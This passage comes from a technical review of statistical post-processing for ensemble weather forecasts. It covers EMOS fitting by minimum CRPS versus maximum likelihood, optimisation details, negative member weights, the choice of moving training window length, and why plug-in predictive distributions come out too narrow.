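| Temperature (K) | CRPS | 1.606 | 2.487 | 68.58% | 5.43 |

For temperature, the likelihood fit gave intervals 9% wider than the CRPS fit. Its coverage was six percentage points above the target, while the CRPS fit's was off by two. The scores hardly differed. For pressure, both fits had coverage close to the target. The paper concludes that minimum CRPS estimation clearly performed better and that likelihood estimation tends to produce distributions that are too wide. The temperature result supports this, but it comes from 39 test days in one region.

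Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that expected CRPS is worse when a forecast's standard deviation is too large by some factor than when it is too small by the same factor. For normal distributions the logarithmic score has the opposite asymmetry. If the true standard deviation is 1, the expected CRPS rises by 0.09 for a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 and by 0.05 for one with a standard deviation of ½. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.32 and 0.81. Comparing forecasts by CRPS alone therefore gives narrow ones some advantage. In the 2005 test, however, the narrower CRPS fits also did very slightly better on the logarithmic score, so the likelihood fits were probably too wide, as the coverage for temperature also suggests.

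### When the two methods agree

The extra width has a more specific cause than the choice of score. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, compared the methods on temperature forecasts from the European Centre's 50-member ensemble for 11 sites in central Europe, at lead times of 6 to 96 hours, from 2011 to 2016. They fitted a separate regression for each site and lead time, 311 in all, and tested each one on data left out of the fit.

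With a normal distribution, the two methods gave different results. For 24-hour forecasts at an Alpine site, the likelihood fit gave a PIT histogram with a hump in the middle. The CRPS fit gave sharper forecasts and a W-shaped histogram, which was flatter in the middle but had peaks near 0.05 and 0.95. Its 90% interval covered too few observations at some lead times, and the likelihood interval covered too many. Neither fit was calibrated because the actual errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, with more very large errors and more very small ones, and no single width can match both.

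They then replaced the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has an extra coefficient for the weight of its tails. At the Alpine site the two methods now gave almost the same forecasts, with nearly flat histograms. Across all sites and lead times, Student's t had a lower CRPS than the normal distribution in 80% of the CRPS fits, and a lower logarithmic score in 97% of the likelihood fits. The logistic distribution, whose tails are between the two in weight, gave most of this improvement. At one lead time, 18 hours, the tails of Student's t were too heavy, and the logistic distribution was best calibrated.

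Gebetsberger and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a simulation. They drew 5,000 observations from a logistic distribution with known coefficients, estimated the coefficients by both methods, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the fitted model was logistic, both methods recovered the true coefficients on average. When it was normal, both methods increased the variance to fit the tails, and maximum likelihood increased it more. A disagreement between the two fits therefore suggests that the assumed distribution is wrong. The researchers did not recommend either method over the other.

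Each of their regressions had nearly 1,900 cases spread over six years. A single station supplies far fewer in a few weeks, so a large gap between the two fits may reflect one or two unusual days, and an extra coefficient for the tails is harder to estimate.

When the normal distribution is correct, maximum likelihood gives more precise estimates from a short record than minimum CRPS estimation, which is less sensitive to outliers. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which documents a software package for scoring forecasts, compares the two methods on 1,000 samples of 500 normal values each. Their errors were similar, but the likelihood estimates of the standard deviation varied slightly less. In a standard large-sample calculation, the standard error of the minimum CRPS estimate is 2% larger than that of the likelihood estimate for the mean and 11% larger for the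 standard deviation. Minimum CRPS estimation therefore needs about 24% more independent cases to estimate the standard deviation equally well.

Other comparisons of the two methods also show small differences. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, used likelihood, citing a 2014 study that had found little advantage in minimum CRPS estimation. For peak wind speeds modelled with a generalized extreme value distribution, *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) found that the two sets of estimates differed by less than two standard errors for every parameter. The CRPS was also flatter than the likelihood along the shape parameter, so minimizing it determined the tail less precisely. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir found likelihood numerically more stable for that distribution and used it there, but fitted their truncated normal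 model by minimizing the CRPS.

Studies still differ on whether to fit EMOS by minimum CRPS or maximum likelihood. *COBASE* (2025), a study of how to rebuild joint forecasts from separate marginals, uses minimum CRPS with 30-day training windows. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) uses maximum likelihood because the two methods perform similarly when the distribution suits the data. This suggests that a forecaster gains more by checking the shape of the distribution than by changing the score.

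### Searching for the minimum

No formula gives the coefficients that minimise either average, so a computer has to search for them, usually with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm. BFGS starts from a guess, computes the slope of the average score with respect to each coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients to lower the score. It estimates the score's curvature from how the slopes change between steps, and uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of the next step. It stops when further steps no longer improve the score. BFGS is called a quasi-Newton method because it approximates the curvature, which Newton's method computes exactly.

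The search has to keep the variance positive, so Gneiting and colleagues replaced d with δ² and searched over δ, which can take any value. They had no trouble with negative values of c. The slope of the fitting criterion with respect to δ is 2δ times its slope with respect to d, so it is zero when δ = 0. If the search starts at zero, δ stays there even if a positive d would fit better, and if it starts close to zero, δ changes slowly. Lang and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling the logarithm of σ as a linear function of the ensemble standard deviation. Any coefficients then give a positive σ, but the width of the forecast distribution responds differently to the ensemble spread.

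Gneiting and colleagues also warn that the search may not reach the best solution overall and that its result can depend on the starting values. This is partly because of the square root in the model. For a normal distribution, the CRPS is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the mean and standard deviation together. If the standard deviation is linear in the spread, as in the model of Jewson and colleagues, the average CRPS over the training cases is also convex in the coefficients, so any minimum is the lowest one. EMOS instead takes the square root of c + dS², which can break this property. In practice, starting values based on past experience usually give good solutions.

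Software packages have different defaults for these choices, which affect the result. *Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (Yuen, Baran and colleagues, 2018) documents an R package that by default fits the normal model by minimizing CRPS with the BFGS algorithm. The user can also start each day's search from the previous day's coefficients, and stopping that search after one step is a way to steady them. By default, the package squares both the members' weights and the variance coefficients, so the weights cannot be negative.

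IMPROVER, the UK Met Office's code for correcting forecasts, also minimises the CRPS but uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which compares scores at several trial points and needs no slopes. Its developers first tried BFGS but dropped it because the results did not match those from R. By default, the search stops when the CRPS settles to within 0.02 in the units of the forecast quantity. For temperature, this tolerance is more than twice the 0.009 gap between the CRPS and likelihood fits in the 2005 test, so the way a computer carries out the fit can matter as much as the score it minimises. If the search runs out of iterations, the code issues a warning and uses the coefficients it has.

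### Correlated members and unstable weights

Even a perfect search cannot give reliable weights to members whose forecasts are nearly identical. Raising the weight of AVN by 0.2 and lowering the weight of ETA by 0.2 changes the predictive mean by 0.2 times the difference between the two forecasts, and the intercept can absorb any constant part of that change. If the forecasts rise and fall together, the remaining change is small on every training day. Many combinations of weights then have almost the same average score, and which one scores best depends on chance features of the training data.

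In ordinary regression, a correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the sampling variance of their weights by at least 1/(1 − r²). The correlations among AVN, ETA and NGM were 0.93 to 0.97, so the factor was at least 7 for the least correlated pair and 17 for the most correlated. Their correlations with the other two members reached 0.92, which gives a factor of at least 6.5.

Unstable weights can still give a stable forecast. If one member's weight is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the errors cancel while the two members agree, but not when they differ. If the ETA forecast has a weight of −0.16, raising that forecast by 5 millibars and leaving the others unchanged lowers the predicted pressure by 0.8 millibars. Gneiting and colleagues often found such negative weights and regarded them as an artefact of the correlations between members.

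A negative weight can also be correct. When a forecaster combines two unbiased forecasts, the less accurate one should get a negative weight if the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger. After bias correction, AVN and ETA had root-mean-square errors of 2.68 and 3.14 millibars in the pressure test, a ratio of 0.85. The two members share a weather model and a forecasting centre, so the correlation between their errors might well be higher than 0.85. ETA's weight was also negative on all 39 test days, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because consecutive training periods share most of their data. A forecaster can test whether the negative weights help by removing them and checking whether the forecasts get worse.

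### The EMOS-plus procedure

EMOS-plus, written EMOS⁺, is the version of the method that allows no negative weights. It works in steps:

1. Fit the ordinary EMOS model. If no weight is negative, stop.
2. Set every negative weight to zero, and recompute the ensemble variance S² from the remaining members.
3. Fit the remaining coefficients again. If any new weight is negative, return to step 2.

For the Hope Airport forecast, the procedure needed two refits:

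| Coefficient | EMOS | After removing ETA | After removing NGM (EMOS⁺) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a | 135.61 | 143.23 | 130.34 |
| AVN weight | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| ETA weight | −0.16 | removed | removed |
| NGM weight | 0.01 | −0.09 | removed |
| GEM weight | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| NOGAPS weight | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| c | 5.74 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| d | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

NGM's weight was positive but negligible until ETA left the equation, then became negative, absorbing part of ETA's negative weight. The combined weight of the three correlated members changed much less than their individual weights, from 0.23 to 0.26 and then 0.31. The data were enough to estimate the group's total weight, but not how to divide it among the members. The constraint worsened the fit only slightly here, raising the standard deviation √c from 2.40 to 2.42 millibars.

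EMOS⁺, which does not allow negative weights, did no worse than EMOS over the whole test. For pressure, the CRPS was 1.389 for EMOS⁺ and 1.393 for EMOS, and for temperature it was 1.606 for both. This suggests that the negative weights carried no useful information. Gneiting and colleagues then discarded ETA and NGM and fitted ordinary EMOS to the three remaining members, which gave a CRPS of 1.388 for pressure. They chose which members to discard using coefficients from the same test days, so this last comparison slightly favours the three-member ensemble. The University of Washington dropped NGM from its ensemble on 1 August 2000, shortly after the test ended.

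Removing members also changed the variance equation. In the pressure test, the estimate of d was mostly negligible with ordinary EMOS but mostly positive with EMOS⁺. Three near-copies among five members distort S², which can hide a real relation between spread and error. For the 40 days before the Hope Airport forecast, however, d was zero in all three fits. The spread-skill correlation was only 0.11 in that period, compared with 0.33 over the full six months.

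The stepwise procedure never restores a member it has removed, even if that member would get a positive weight once others had been removed. IMPROVER writes each weight as a square, which keeps all members available throughout the search, although a weight that starts at zero stays there. Another option is to penalise unusual weights instead of forbidding negative ones. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) describes a two-stage fit that estimates the weights by penalised least squares and then finds c and d by minimum CRPS. If the members are interchangeable, the ensemble mean is the only predictor and the problem does not arise.

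### What the fit assumes

The likelihood formula treats the training cases as independent, but they seldom are, because a misplaced storm spoils the forecasts at many stations on the same day. The Washington researchers estimated one set of coefficients per day for the whole region. They had an average of about 157 pressure observations on each day the ensemble ran, so a 40-day training period held some 6,300 cases but only 40 weather situations, many of them similar to the day before. This dependence makes the estimates noisier than the number of cases suggests, whichever score the forecaster uses, but it does not shift them in any particular direction. EMOS then treats the estimates as exact, so its predictive variance leaves out this noise.

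Fitting a single set of coefficients also assumes that the relation between forecast and observation was constant throughout the training period and still holds today. Suppose a model's cold bias shrinks steadily from 3 degrees to 1 degree over the training period. If the weights sum to 1, the fitted intercept will be near 2, so today's predictive mean will be about one degree too warm. The drift also adds about 0.3 square degrees to the fitted variance, because a constant intercept leaves this systematic change in the residuals, where it counts as random error. A shorter training period reduces both errors, but a different score or a better search for the coefficients cannot correct them.

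## How a moving training window works and how long it should be

EMOS forecasters usually re-estimate the coefficients every day using only the latest n days of data, which keeps outdated cases out of the fit. These days form a moving window, also called a sliding or rolling window. The forecaster has to choose an n large enough to limit noise in the coefficients but small enough to keep them up to date.

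### One daily update

A forecast becomes a training case only when the matching observation arrives. Gneiting and colleagues give the dates for one of their 40-day windows. On 30 June 2000 they issued forecasts for 48 hours ahead. The newest case they could use came from the ensemble run of 28 June, whose forecasts were for 30 June. A run from 29 June would have been too recent, because its forecasts were for 1 July. The oldest case came from the run of 15 April. On each new forecast day the forecaster repeats four steps:

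1. Pair the newest observations with the forecasts made for that moment, and add these cases to the window.
2. Remove the cases of the oldest day, so that the window again holds n days.
3. Minimise the average score over the cases now in the window, which gives new values of a, the weights, c and d.
4. Apply these coefficients to the members of the latest ensemble run.

Consecutive 40-day windows share 39 of their 40 days, so the best coefficients seldom change much overnight.

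The 40 days in this example are days with both forecasts and observations. The Washington ensemble ran on only 102 of the 171 days between 12 January and 30 June 2000, and the 40 runs in the window above were spread over 75 calendar days. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, count calendar days instead. For a forecast for noon UTC on 31 March 2013, from a run that started on the evening of 29 March, a 30-day window holds observations from 28 February to 29 March at ten Hungarian cities, 300 cases in all. So two studies can report similar values of n for quite different stretches of the past.

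The longer the lead time, the longer forecasters must wait for the observations needed to verify a forecast. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) therefore train the forecast for the d-th day of a run starting on day t on the 60 runs from day t − d − 60 to day t − d − 1. For the seventh forecast day, these runs started between 67 and 8 days earlier, so their forecasts for that lead time had all verified before day t. A researcher working from an archive can easily forget to subtract d, since the later observations are already in the file. The fit would then use observations that were not available on day t, and the scores would look too good. Wang and her co-authors did not allow for the delay before observations reach forecasters, so a working system would have to shift its window slightly earlier.

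### The moving average inside EMOS

The average score that the forecaster minimises is a moving average, since each day one day's scores drop out and another day's come in. In the simplest version of EMOS, the correction to the forecast is a moving average as well. Let the ensemble mean X̄ be the only predictor, fix its coefficient b at 1, hold the variance constant, and write eᵢ = Yᵢ − X̄ᵢ for the error of the ensemble mean on day i. Maximum likelihood then minimises

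½ log(2πc) + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − a)² / (2c).

Whatever the value of c, the minimum lies at

a = (1/n) Σ eᵢ,

which is the plain average of the last n errors. If the ensemble mean has been 1.2 °C too cold on average over the window, the forecaster adds 1.2 °C to today's value. A day later, a changes by the difference between the error that enters and the error that leaves, divided by n. With n = 40, replacing an error of 1 °C with one of 5 °C raises the correction by 0.1 °C.

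The full model differs from this plain average in two ways. First, when the variance depends on the ensemble spread, a likelihood fit gives each day a weight of 1/σᵢ², so errors on uncertain days count for less. Second, minimum CRPS estimation chooses a so that the PIT values in the window average one half, instead of requiring the remaining errors to average zero. This is because the slope of the CRPS with respect to the predictive mean is 1 − 2Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the PIT value. A single huge error can move its PIT value no further than 0 or 1, which limits its effect on the correction.

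In time-series analysis, "moving average" also has a different meaning. A moving-average process of order q is a model of how a series arises:

eₜ = uₜ + θ₁uₜ₋₁ + … + θ_q uₜ₋q,

where the u's are independent random shocks that nobody observes directly. The coefficients θ belong to the series, and they need not be equal or sum to 1. A moving window, by contrast, is a calculation on observed errors, and the forecaster decides its length.

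Errors in forecasts issued on consecutive days can be correlated because the forecast periods overlap. Monday's 48-hour forecast covers the weather up to Wednesday and Tuesday's covers it up to Thursday, so an unexpected change in the weather between Tuesday and Wednesday causes errors in both. If the forecasts have no other faults, their errors follow a moving-average process of order 1, in which errors on adjacent days are correlated and errors further apart are not. This correlation affects the best length of the training window.

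### Noise against drift

The simple correction is easy enough to analyse exactly. Suppose that the true bias drifts by δ a day, and that the daily errors scatter independently around it with standard deviation σ. The forecast is for tomorrow, and the training errors are between 1 and n days older than the target. Averaging n independent errors leaves a variance of σ²/n. The average age of the errors is (n + 1)/2 days, so the correction lags behind the true bias by δ(n + 1)/2. The expected squared error of the correction is the variance plus the squared lag:

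σ²/n + δ²(n + 1)²/4.

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

n²(n + 1) = 2σ²/δ².

For example, let σ be 2.5 °C and let δ be 0.02 °C a day, or 0.6 °C a month. A bias that swings 1.2 °C either side of its yearly average drifts at about this rate when it is changing fastest. The right-hand side is then 31,250, and the best n is about 31. The forecast's total mean squared error also includes the day's own scatter, with variance σ² = 6.25, which no correction can remove. The table compares window lengths by this total.

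| Window (days) | Noise, σ²/n | Drift, δ²(n + 1)²/4 | Increase in total squared error over the best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.012 | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.044 | 0.8% |
| 31 | 0.202 | 0.102 | none |
| 45 | 0.139 | 0.212 | 0.7% |
| 60 | 0.104 | 0.372 | 2.6% |
| 90 | 0.069 | 0.828 | 9.1% |

Any window from 20 to 45 days long raises the total squared error by less than 1% compared with the best window, or the root-mean-square error by about 0.01 °C. Moderate mistakes in n matter little because even the best window adds only 0.30 to the 6.25 of squared error that is present whatever the window length. In this example, a window ten days too short (21 days) adds 0.042 to the minimum squared error, while one ten days too long (41 days) adds 0.025.

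The best length also changes slowly with the assumptions, because it depends on the cube root of (σ/δ)². Halving the drift from 0.02 to 0.01 °C a day lengthens the best window from 31 to about 50 days, and doubling it to 0.04 °C shortens the window to about 20. With no drift, the best window is the whole record. A seasonal bias hardly changes near its yearly extremes and changes quickly in between, so no single length is best all year.

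EMOS has more coefficients than this example, and each adds noise. In ordinary regression with p coefficients, the noise term is roughly pσ²/n instead of σ²/n. Estimating both a and b lengthens the best window from 31 to about 39 days, and estimating an intercept and five member weights lengthens it to about 57. The alternative to a longer window is a smaller model. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes a neural network that its developers refitted every day on a 40-day window. They made the network smaller to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the training data.

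Correlated errors also make the best window longer, because each error partly repeats its neighbours. If errors on adjacent days have a correlation of 0.3 and errors further apart have none, as might happen with overlapping 48-hour forecasts, the variance of the average rises to about 1.6σ²/n and the best window lengthens to about 36 days. The effect is weaker at a lead time of one day, because tomorrow's error tends to resemble the newest error in the window, which favours recent data.

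Gaps in the record shorten the best window when n counts available days. The 40 runs in the Washington window spanned 75 days, so consecutive cases were nearly two days apart on average. This almost doubles the drift per case, which reduces the best length in the simple example to about 20 cases. Pooling many stations also shortens the best window because it reduces the noise.

### Equal weights or decaying weights

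An ordinary moving window gives each case full weight until it drops out. In a window of n days, one unusually large error therefore shifts the correction by 1/n of the error's size for n days. When the error leaves the window, the correction jumps back, although nothing in the weather or the model has changed.

Exponentially decaying weights avoid the jump. The forecaster multiplies the score of each case by a factor λ, slightly below 1, for every day of its age. For the simple correction, this amounts to a one-line daily update:

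new a = λ × old a + (1 − λ) × newest error.

With these weights, the average age of the errors is 1/(1 − λ) days and the noise term is σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). If λ = (n − 1)/(n + 1), both equal those of an equal-weight window of n days, so the two methods have the same expected squared error under a steady drift. A 31-day window corresponds to λ = 0.9375 and an average age of 16 days.

Publications on decaying weights often give the length of the memory as 1/(1 − λ), as *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) and *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) do. A memory of 16 days by this definition is comparable to a 31-day window.

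The methods do differ after a sudden change. If an upgrade to the weather model shifts its bias overnight, data from the old model still carry 68% of the weight in a 31-day window ten days later, against 52% under decaying weights with λ = 0.9375. After 31 days, the window holds no old data, while the decaying weights give them 14%.

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) summarises a 2013 study by the economists Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, who derived the weights that minimise the expected squared forecast error. When coefficients change often and by small amounts, these weights are close to exponential. When coefficients jump once between two states, the weights are constant within each state and differ between the states.

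Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that using some data from before a jump can be better than discarding all of it. In the weather example, with σ = 2.5 °C, suppose that a model upgrade five days ago shifted the bias by 1 °C. A correction based on only the five new errors has an expected squared error of 6.25/5 = 1.25. Adding the last five errors of the old model halves the variance to 0.625 but introduces a bias of 0.5 °C, which adds 0.25, so the expected squared error falls to 0.875. Fifty days after the upgrade, an even split would be worse than using the new errors alone, because 50 old and 50 new errors give an expected squared error of 0.31, against 0.125 for the 50 new ones.

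Nobody knows in advance how fast the bias will drift or when it will jump, so a forecaster can average forecasts from several decay rates. The 2024 summary suggests values of λ between 0.96 and 0.99, which match equal-weight windows of 49 to 199 days. The method in *Hedging Memory Horizons* runs several decay rates and adjusts the weight of each as new observations come in. Schefzik and colleagues list similar adaptive schemes for weather forecasts but describe windows of 20 to 40 days as the common choice. The equal-weight window has probably lasted because it is simple and because more elaborate schemes gain little when the bias drifts slowly.

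### The Pacific Northwest experiment

Gneiting and colleagues tested this trade-off when they introduced EMOS, fitting sea level pressure forecasts with every window length from 19 to 62 days. To score every length on the same days, they left the first 63 days on which the ensemble ran out of the test. That left 39 test days between 24 April and 30 June 2000.

The mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about constant from 30 to 45 days, and then rose. The CRPS and the logarithmic score followed similar patterns. The paper attributes the slow loss of skill beyond 45 days to biases that vary with the season, but this is a presumption because the experiment did not separate causes. Its summary reports substantial gains from going "beyond 30 days", although the curves it describes had already levelled off by then.

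Windows under 30 days also gave distributions that were too narrow, with too few observations inside the 66⅔% intervals. Coverage was close to nominal for windows of 30 to 60 days. The intervals widened as the window grew, except between 30 and 40 days, where their width hardly changed. The researchers chose 40 days for pressure, following the principle of sharpness subject to calibration. They found that the same length worked well for temperature, but warned that other variables, lead times, seasons and regions might need other lengths.

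The number of days in the window limits the fit much more than the number of cases does, which helps explain the narrow distributions. Because the researchers pooled all stations in the region, even a 19-day window held about 3,000 pressure cases, more than eight coefficients should need. But those cases came from at most 19 weather situations.

The researchers chose the window length using the same 39 days on which they reported the skill of EMOS. Choosing a setting on the test data generally makes a method look better than it will be on new data, because the choice partly fits chance features of those data. Here the benefit must have been small, because the scores were nearly the same for any window between 30 and 45 days, while EMOS beat the smoothed raw ensemble by 0.22 millibars in CRPS (1.39 against 1.61). EMOS would almost certainly have kept that lead with a window chosen on other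 data. The comparison with the bias-corrected ensemble was slightly less fair, because its simpler regressions used the window chosen for EMOS and might have done better with a shorter one.

The 40-day window is much less certain than the advantage of EMOS. It comes from one variable in one region during a single spring, and the nominal 40 days spanned about two and a half months. It has still become a convention. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021), a study of wind speed and power forecasts, calls rolling windows of 40 days "a sort of solid protocol". Its more detailed model needed at least a year of data, so the study applied that model first and then corrected the result with an ordinary EMOS fit on the latest 40 days.

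### The Hungarian comparison

Baran, Horányi and Nemoda used a longer test period. They compared EMOS with Bayesian model averaging on 42-hour forecasts for ten Hungarian cities, using the national weather service's 11-member ensemble from April 2012 to March 2013. They tried every window length from 10 to 60 calendar days and scored them all on the same 298 days.

The scores of both methods hardly changed with windows longer than 32 days for temperature and about 25 days for wind speed. The researchers chose 35 days for temperature and 43 for wind speed. Their figures show that the exact length matters little. The two versions of EMOS below differ only in whether the ten perturbed members share one weight or form two groups of five.

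| Temperature, EMOS | Window with the lowest CRPS | CRPS there | CRPS at 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of perturbed members | 58 days | 1.0734 | 1.0751 |
| Two groups of perturbed members | 36 days | 1.0747 | 1.0756 |

Splitting the perturbed members into two groups, a minor change to the model, moved the best window from 58 days to 36. In the two-group version, moving from 36 to 35 days changed the CRPS by 0.0009, half the difference between 58 and 35 days in the version without the split. Differences this small are mostly chance, so the exact window length that gives the lowest CRPS means very little.

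The choice of window had little effect on how the methods ranked. For temperature, EMOS had better CRPS and error scores than Bayesian model averaging at every window length. At 35 days the gap in CRPS was 0.015, nearly nine times what EMOS lost by using 35 days instead of 58. For wind speed, too, the methods ranked the same on each score at all lengths. The researchers still preferred Bayesian model averaging overall for temperature, because its intervals were narrower and their coverage was closer to the nominal 83.3%, while the EMOS intervals covered too many observations with every window longer than 12 days. A longer window would not have fixed this, because coverage rose slightly as the window grew.

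Like the Washington group, the Hungarian researchers chose the window length using the same days they used for the final comparison, apart from a few weeks at the start. The scores varied so little with window length that this could have changed the results only in the third decimal place.

Forecast error depends on window length in a similar way for economic series, but on very different time scales. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) varied the window for monthly inflation forecasts from 60 to 360 months. Accuracy improved strongly up to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked best. For the volatility of financial prices, 125 days was too short, but errors barely changed between 250 and 1,000 days, and using all past data did about as well. This is expected when the relation drifts very slowly. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses a simulated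 economy to compare estimates of a slowly changing coefficient from windows of 40, 80 and 160 periods. The shortest window gave an erratic path, the longest gave a smooth one that lagged the true values, and the middle one had the smallest error.

### Choosing the length on separate data

A sound procedure uses different days to choose n and to measure skill. *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012), another study of a University of Washington ensemble, is a good example. The researchers compared window lengths on forecasts from 2007 and chose 30 days for a fit to the whole region and 40 days for separate fits at each station. They then kept these lengths when measuring skill on forecasts from 2008. For the regional fit, the 2007 scores differed by less than half a percent between 25 and 60 days, and any length from 20 to 80 days worked well.

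A forecaster can apply the same procedure to any archive. The earlier part should cover all seasons, because the best length for spring may be wrong for late summer. On this part, the forecaster runs the complete daily update for each candidate length and scores all candidates on the same target days. Otherwise, shorter windows could start earlier and be scored on easier or harder weather. Where the curve of score against window length is flat, a length well inside the flat part is safer than the exact minimum, which will probably be elsewhere next year. The forecaster then runs the chosen length once on the later part and reports that score.

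Most machine-learning studies use an equivalent procedure to choose settings other than the window. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), which used a fixed training period rather than a moving window, trained its models on data from 2010 to 2014 and used 2015 to choose among variants. It then refitted the chosen variants on all six years and tested them on 2016.

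Many EMOS studies still choose the window length on the test days. Möller, Spazzini and colleagues (2018), in *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature*, compared window lengths for EMOS on the same 1,000 days and five stations that they later used to compare EMOS with a new method. They settled on 40 days for forecasts one day ahead and up to 200 days for forecasts ten days ahead. Choosing the window on the test days probably favoured EMOS, the benchmark in their study, which makes the new method's reported advantage at longer lead times a little more convincing.

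When the record is short, a longer training window leaves too few days for testing. Kocsis and Baran had only five months of forecasts from the European Centre's AI ensemble, and their 60-day window left 79 days for testing. They had also tried a 30-day window, but it gave unstable fits at lead times beyond ten days.

With so little data, the forecaster can choose n again each time the model is refitted. Each morning, the forecaster scores every candidate length on the forecasts it would have produced for days that have already verified, and uses the length with the lowest average score for today's forecast. A day's outcome therefore can't affect the window length used to forecast it. The chosen length may jump around when the candidates are nearly equal, but the jumps then have little effect on forecast quality.

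Economists have developed formal versions of such rules. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, treat the problem like bandwidth selection, the choice of how many neighbouring points to average when smoothing a curve. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) proves, without assuming that one true window length exists, that a window chosen from the data can forecast as well as the best window in the candidate range in large samples. In the paper's simulations, the selected window also did nearly as well as the full sample when the relation was constant.

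A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single length. *Out-Of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* warns against data snooping, which here means repeating a test with many window lengths until one gives a significant result by chance. It proposes tests that judge a forecasting method over a wide range of lengths at once. The Hungarian finding that EMOS beat its rival at every length is an informal version of the same idea. To judge whether two lengths perform differently by more than chance, a forecaster can resample the test period in blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring days. Wang and colleagues used seven-day blocks and 1,000 resamples.

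The choice of window also depends on the score used to compare candidates. Wang and colleagues fitted a 60-day rolling EMOS to temperature forecasts from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI ensemble. Over the first seven forecast days, it lowered the CRPS from 0.964 to 0.687 K. The raw ensemble forecast local heat records only 37% as often as they occurred, but after EMOS it forecast them almost twice as often as they occurred. Very hot days are too rare to have much influence on an average CRPS, so a window that minimises it can still give poor probabilities for records. A forecaster who issues heat warnings should also compare window lengths on those probabilities, which takes many more test days than comparing average scores.

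## What too few training data do to the fitted distribution

Even with a well-chosen training window, the estimated coefficients are noisy. EMOS puts them into the formula for the predictive distribution as if they were the true values, which gives what statisticians call a plug-in distribution. This hardly matters with a long, stable record, but with a few weeks of data the distribution is too narrow, as it was in the 2005 pressure test for windows under 30 days.

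### Why plug-in distributions are too narrow

The simple correction a is the average of the last n errors. If the errors scatter independently, with variance σ², around a constant bias, a minimizes the sum of squared distances to the n training errors, so it fits them better than the true bias does. After correction, the squared training errors therefore average σ²(1 − 1/n), which is less than σ². On a new day, the error scatters around the true bias, and a differs from that bias with variance σ²/n, so the squared error after correction averages σ²(1 + 1/n).

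The variance estimated from the window is too small for two reasons. The fit tuned a to the training cases, which accounts for one 1/n, and the fitted variance leaves out the uncertainty of a itself, which accounts for the other. If the mean has p coefficients, each term grows to about p/n. With an intercept, five member weights and 40 independent cases, the variance inside the window would average 0.85σ², against 1.15σ² for new forecasts similar to the training ones, and the prediction intervals would be 14% too short. The Washington fits pooled thousands of cases from 40 weather situations, so their intervals were probably between zero and 14% too short.

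Textbooks warned about the problem in the early 1990s, but plug-in forecasts, which treat the fitted parameters as exact, remain common. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) uses simulations for 18 distributions to show that these forecasts give too little probability to the tails. The relative error grows with smaller samples, rarer events, and more predictors. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the more complex methods for merging forecasts produced distributions that were too narrow when trained on 20 cases, while simple averaging still produced ones that were too wide.

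### The exact result for ordinary regression

For ordinary MOS regression, where the error variance is constant, statisticians know the correct predictive distribution exactly. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the ensemble means of the n training cases, x̄ their average, and x* today's ensemble mean. Let s² be the sum of the squared training residuals divided by n − 2. The plug-in forecast is a normal distribution with mean a + bx* and variance s². The distribution that allows for the estimation error is a Student t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, centred on the same mean, with squared scale

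s² [ 1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ].

Each part of the result has its own source:

- The 1 stands for the scatter of the weather around the regression line, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line exactly.
- The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line.
- The last term comes from uncertainty about its slope. A small error in slope does no harm at the centre of the training data, and its effect grows with the distance from there.
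- The t distribution replaces the normal because s² is also an estimate. If s² happens to be too small, large errores occur more often than a normal curve allows, so the t distribution has heavier tails.

The formula applies if the errors are independent and normal and the regression has the right form. It gives the same mean as the plug-in forecast and changes only the uncertainty.

With n = 20, s = 2 °C and a forecast exactly at the centre of the training data, the plug-in 90% interval reaches 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 °C on either side of the mean. The correct interval uses a multiplier of 1.734, from the t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, and a scale of 2 × √1.05, so it reaches 3.55 °C and is 8% wider. The plug-in interval contains the observation 87% of the time, which is the probability that a t variable with 18 degrees of freedom lies within 1.645/√1.05 = 1.605 of zero.

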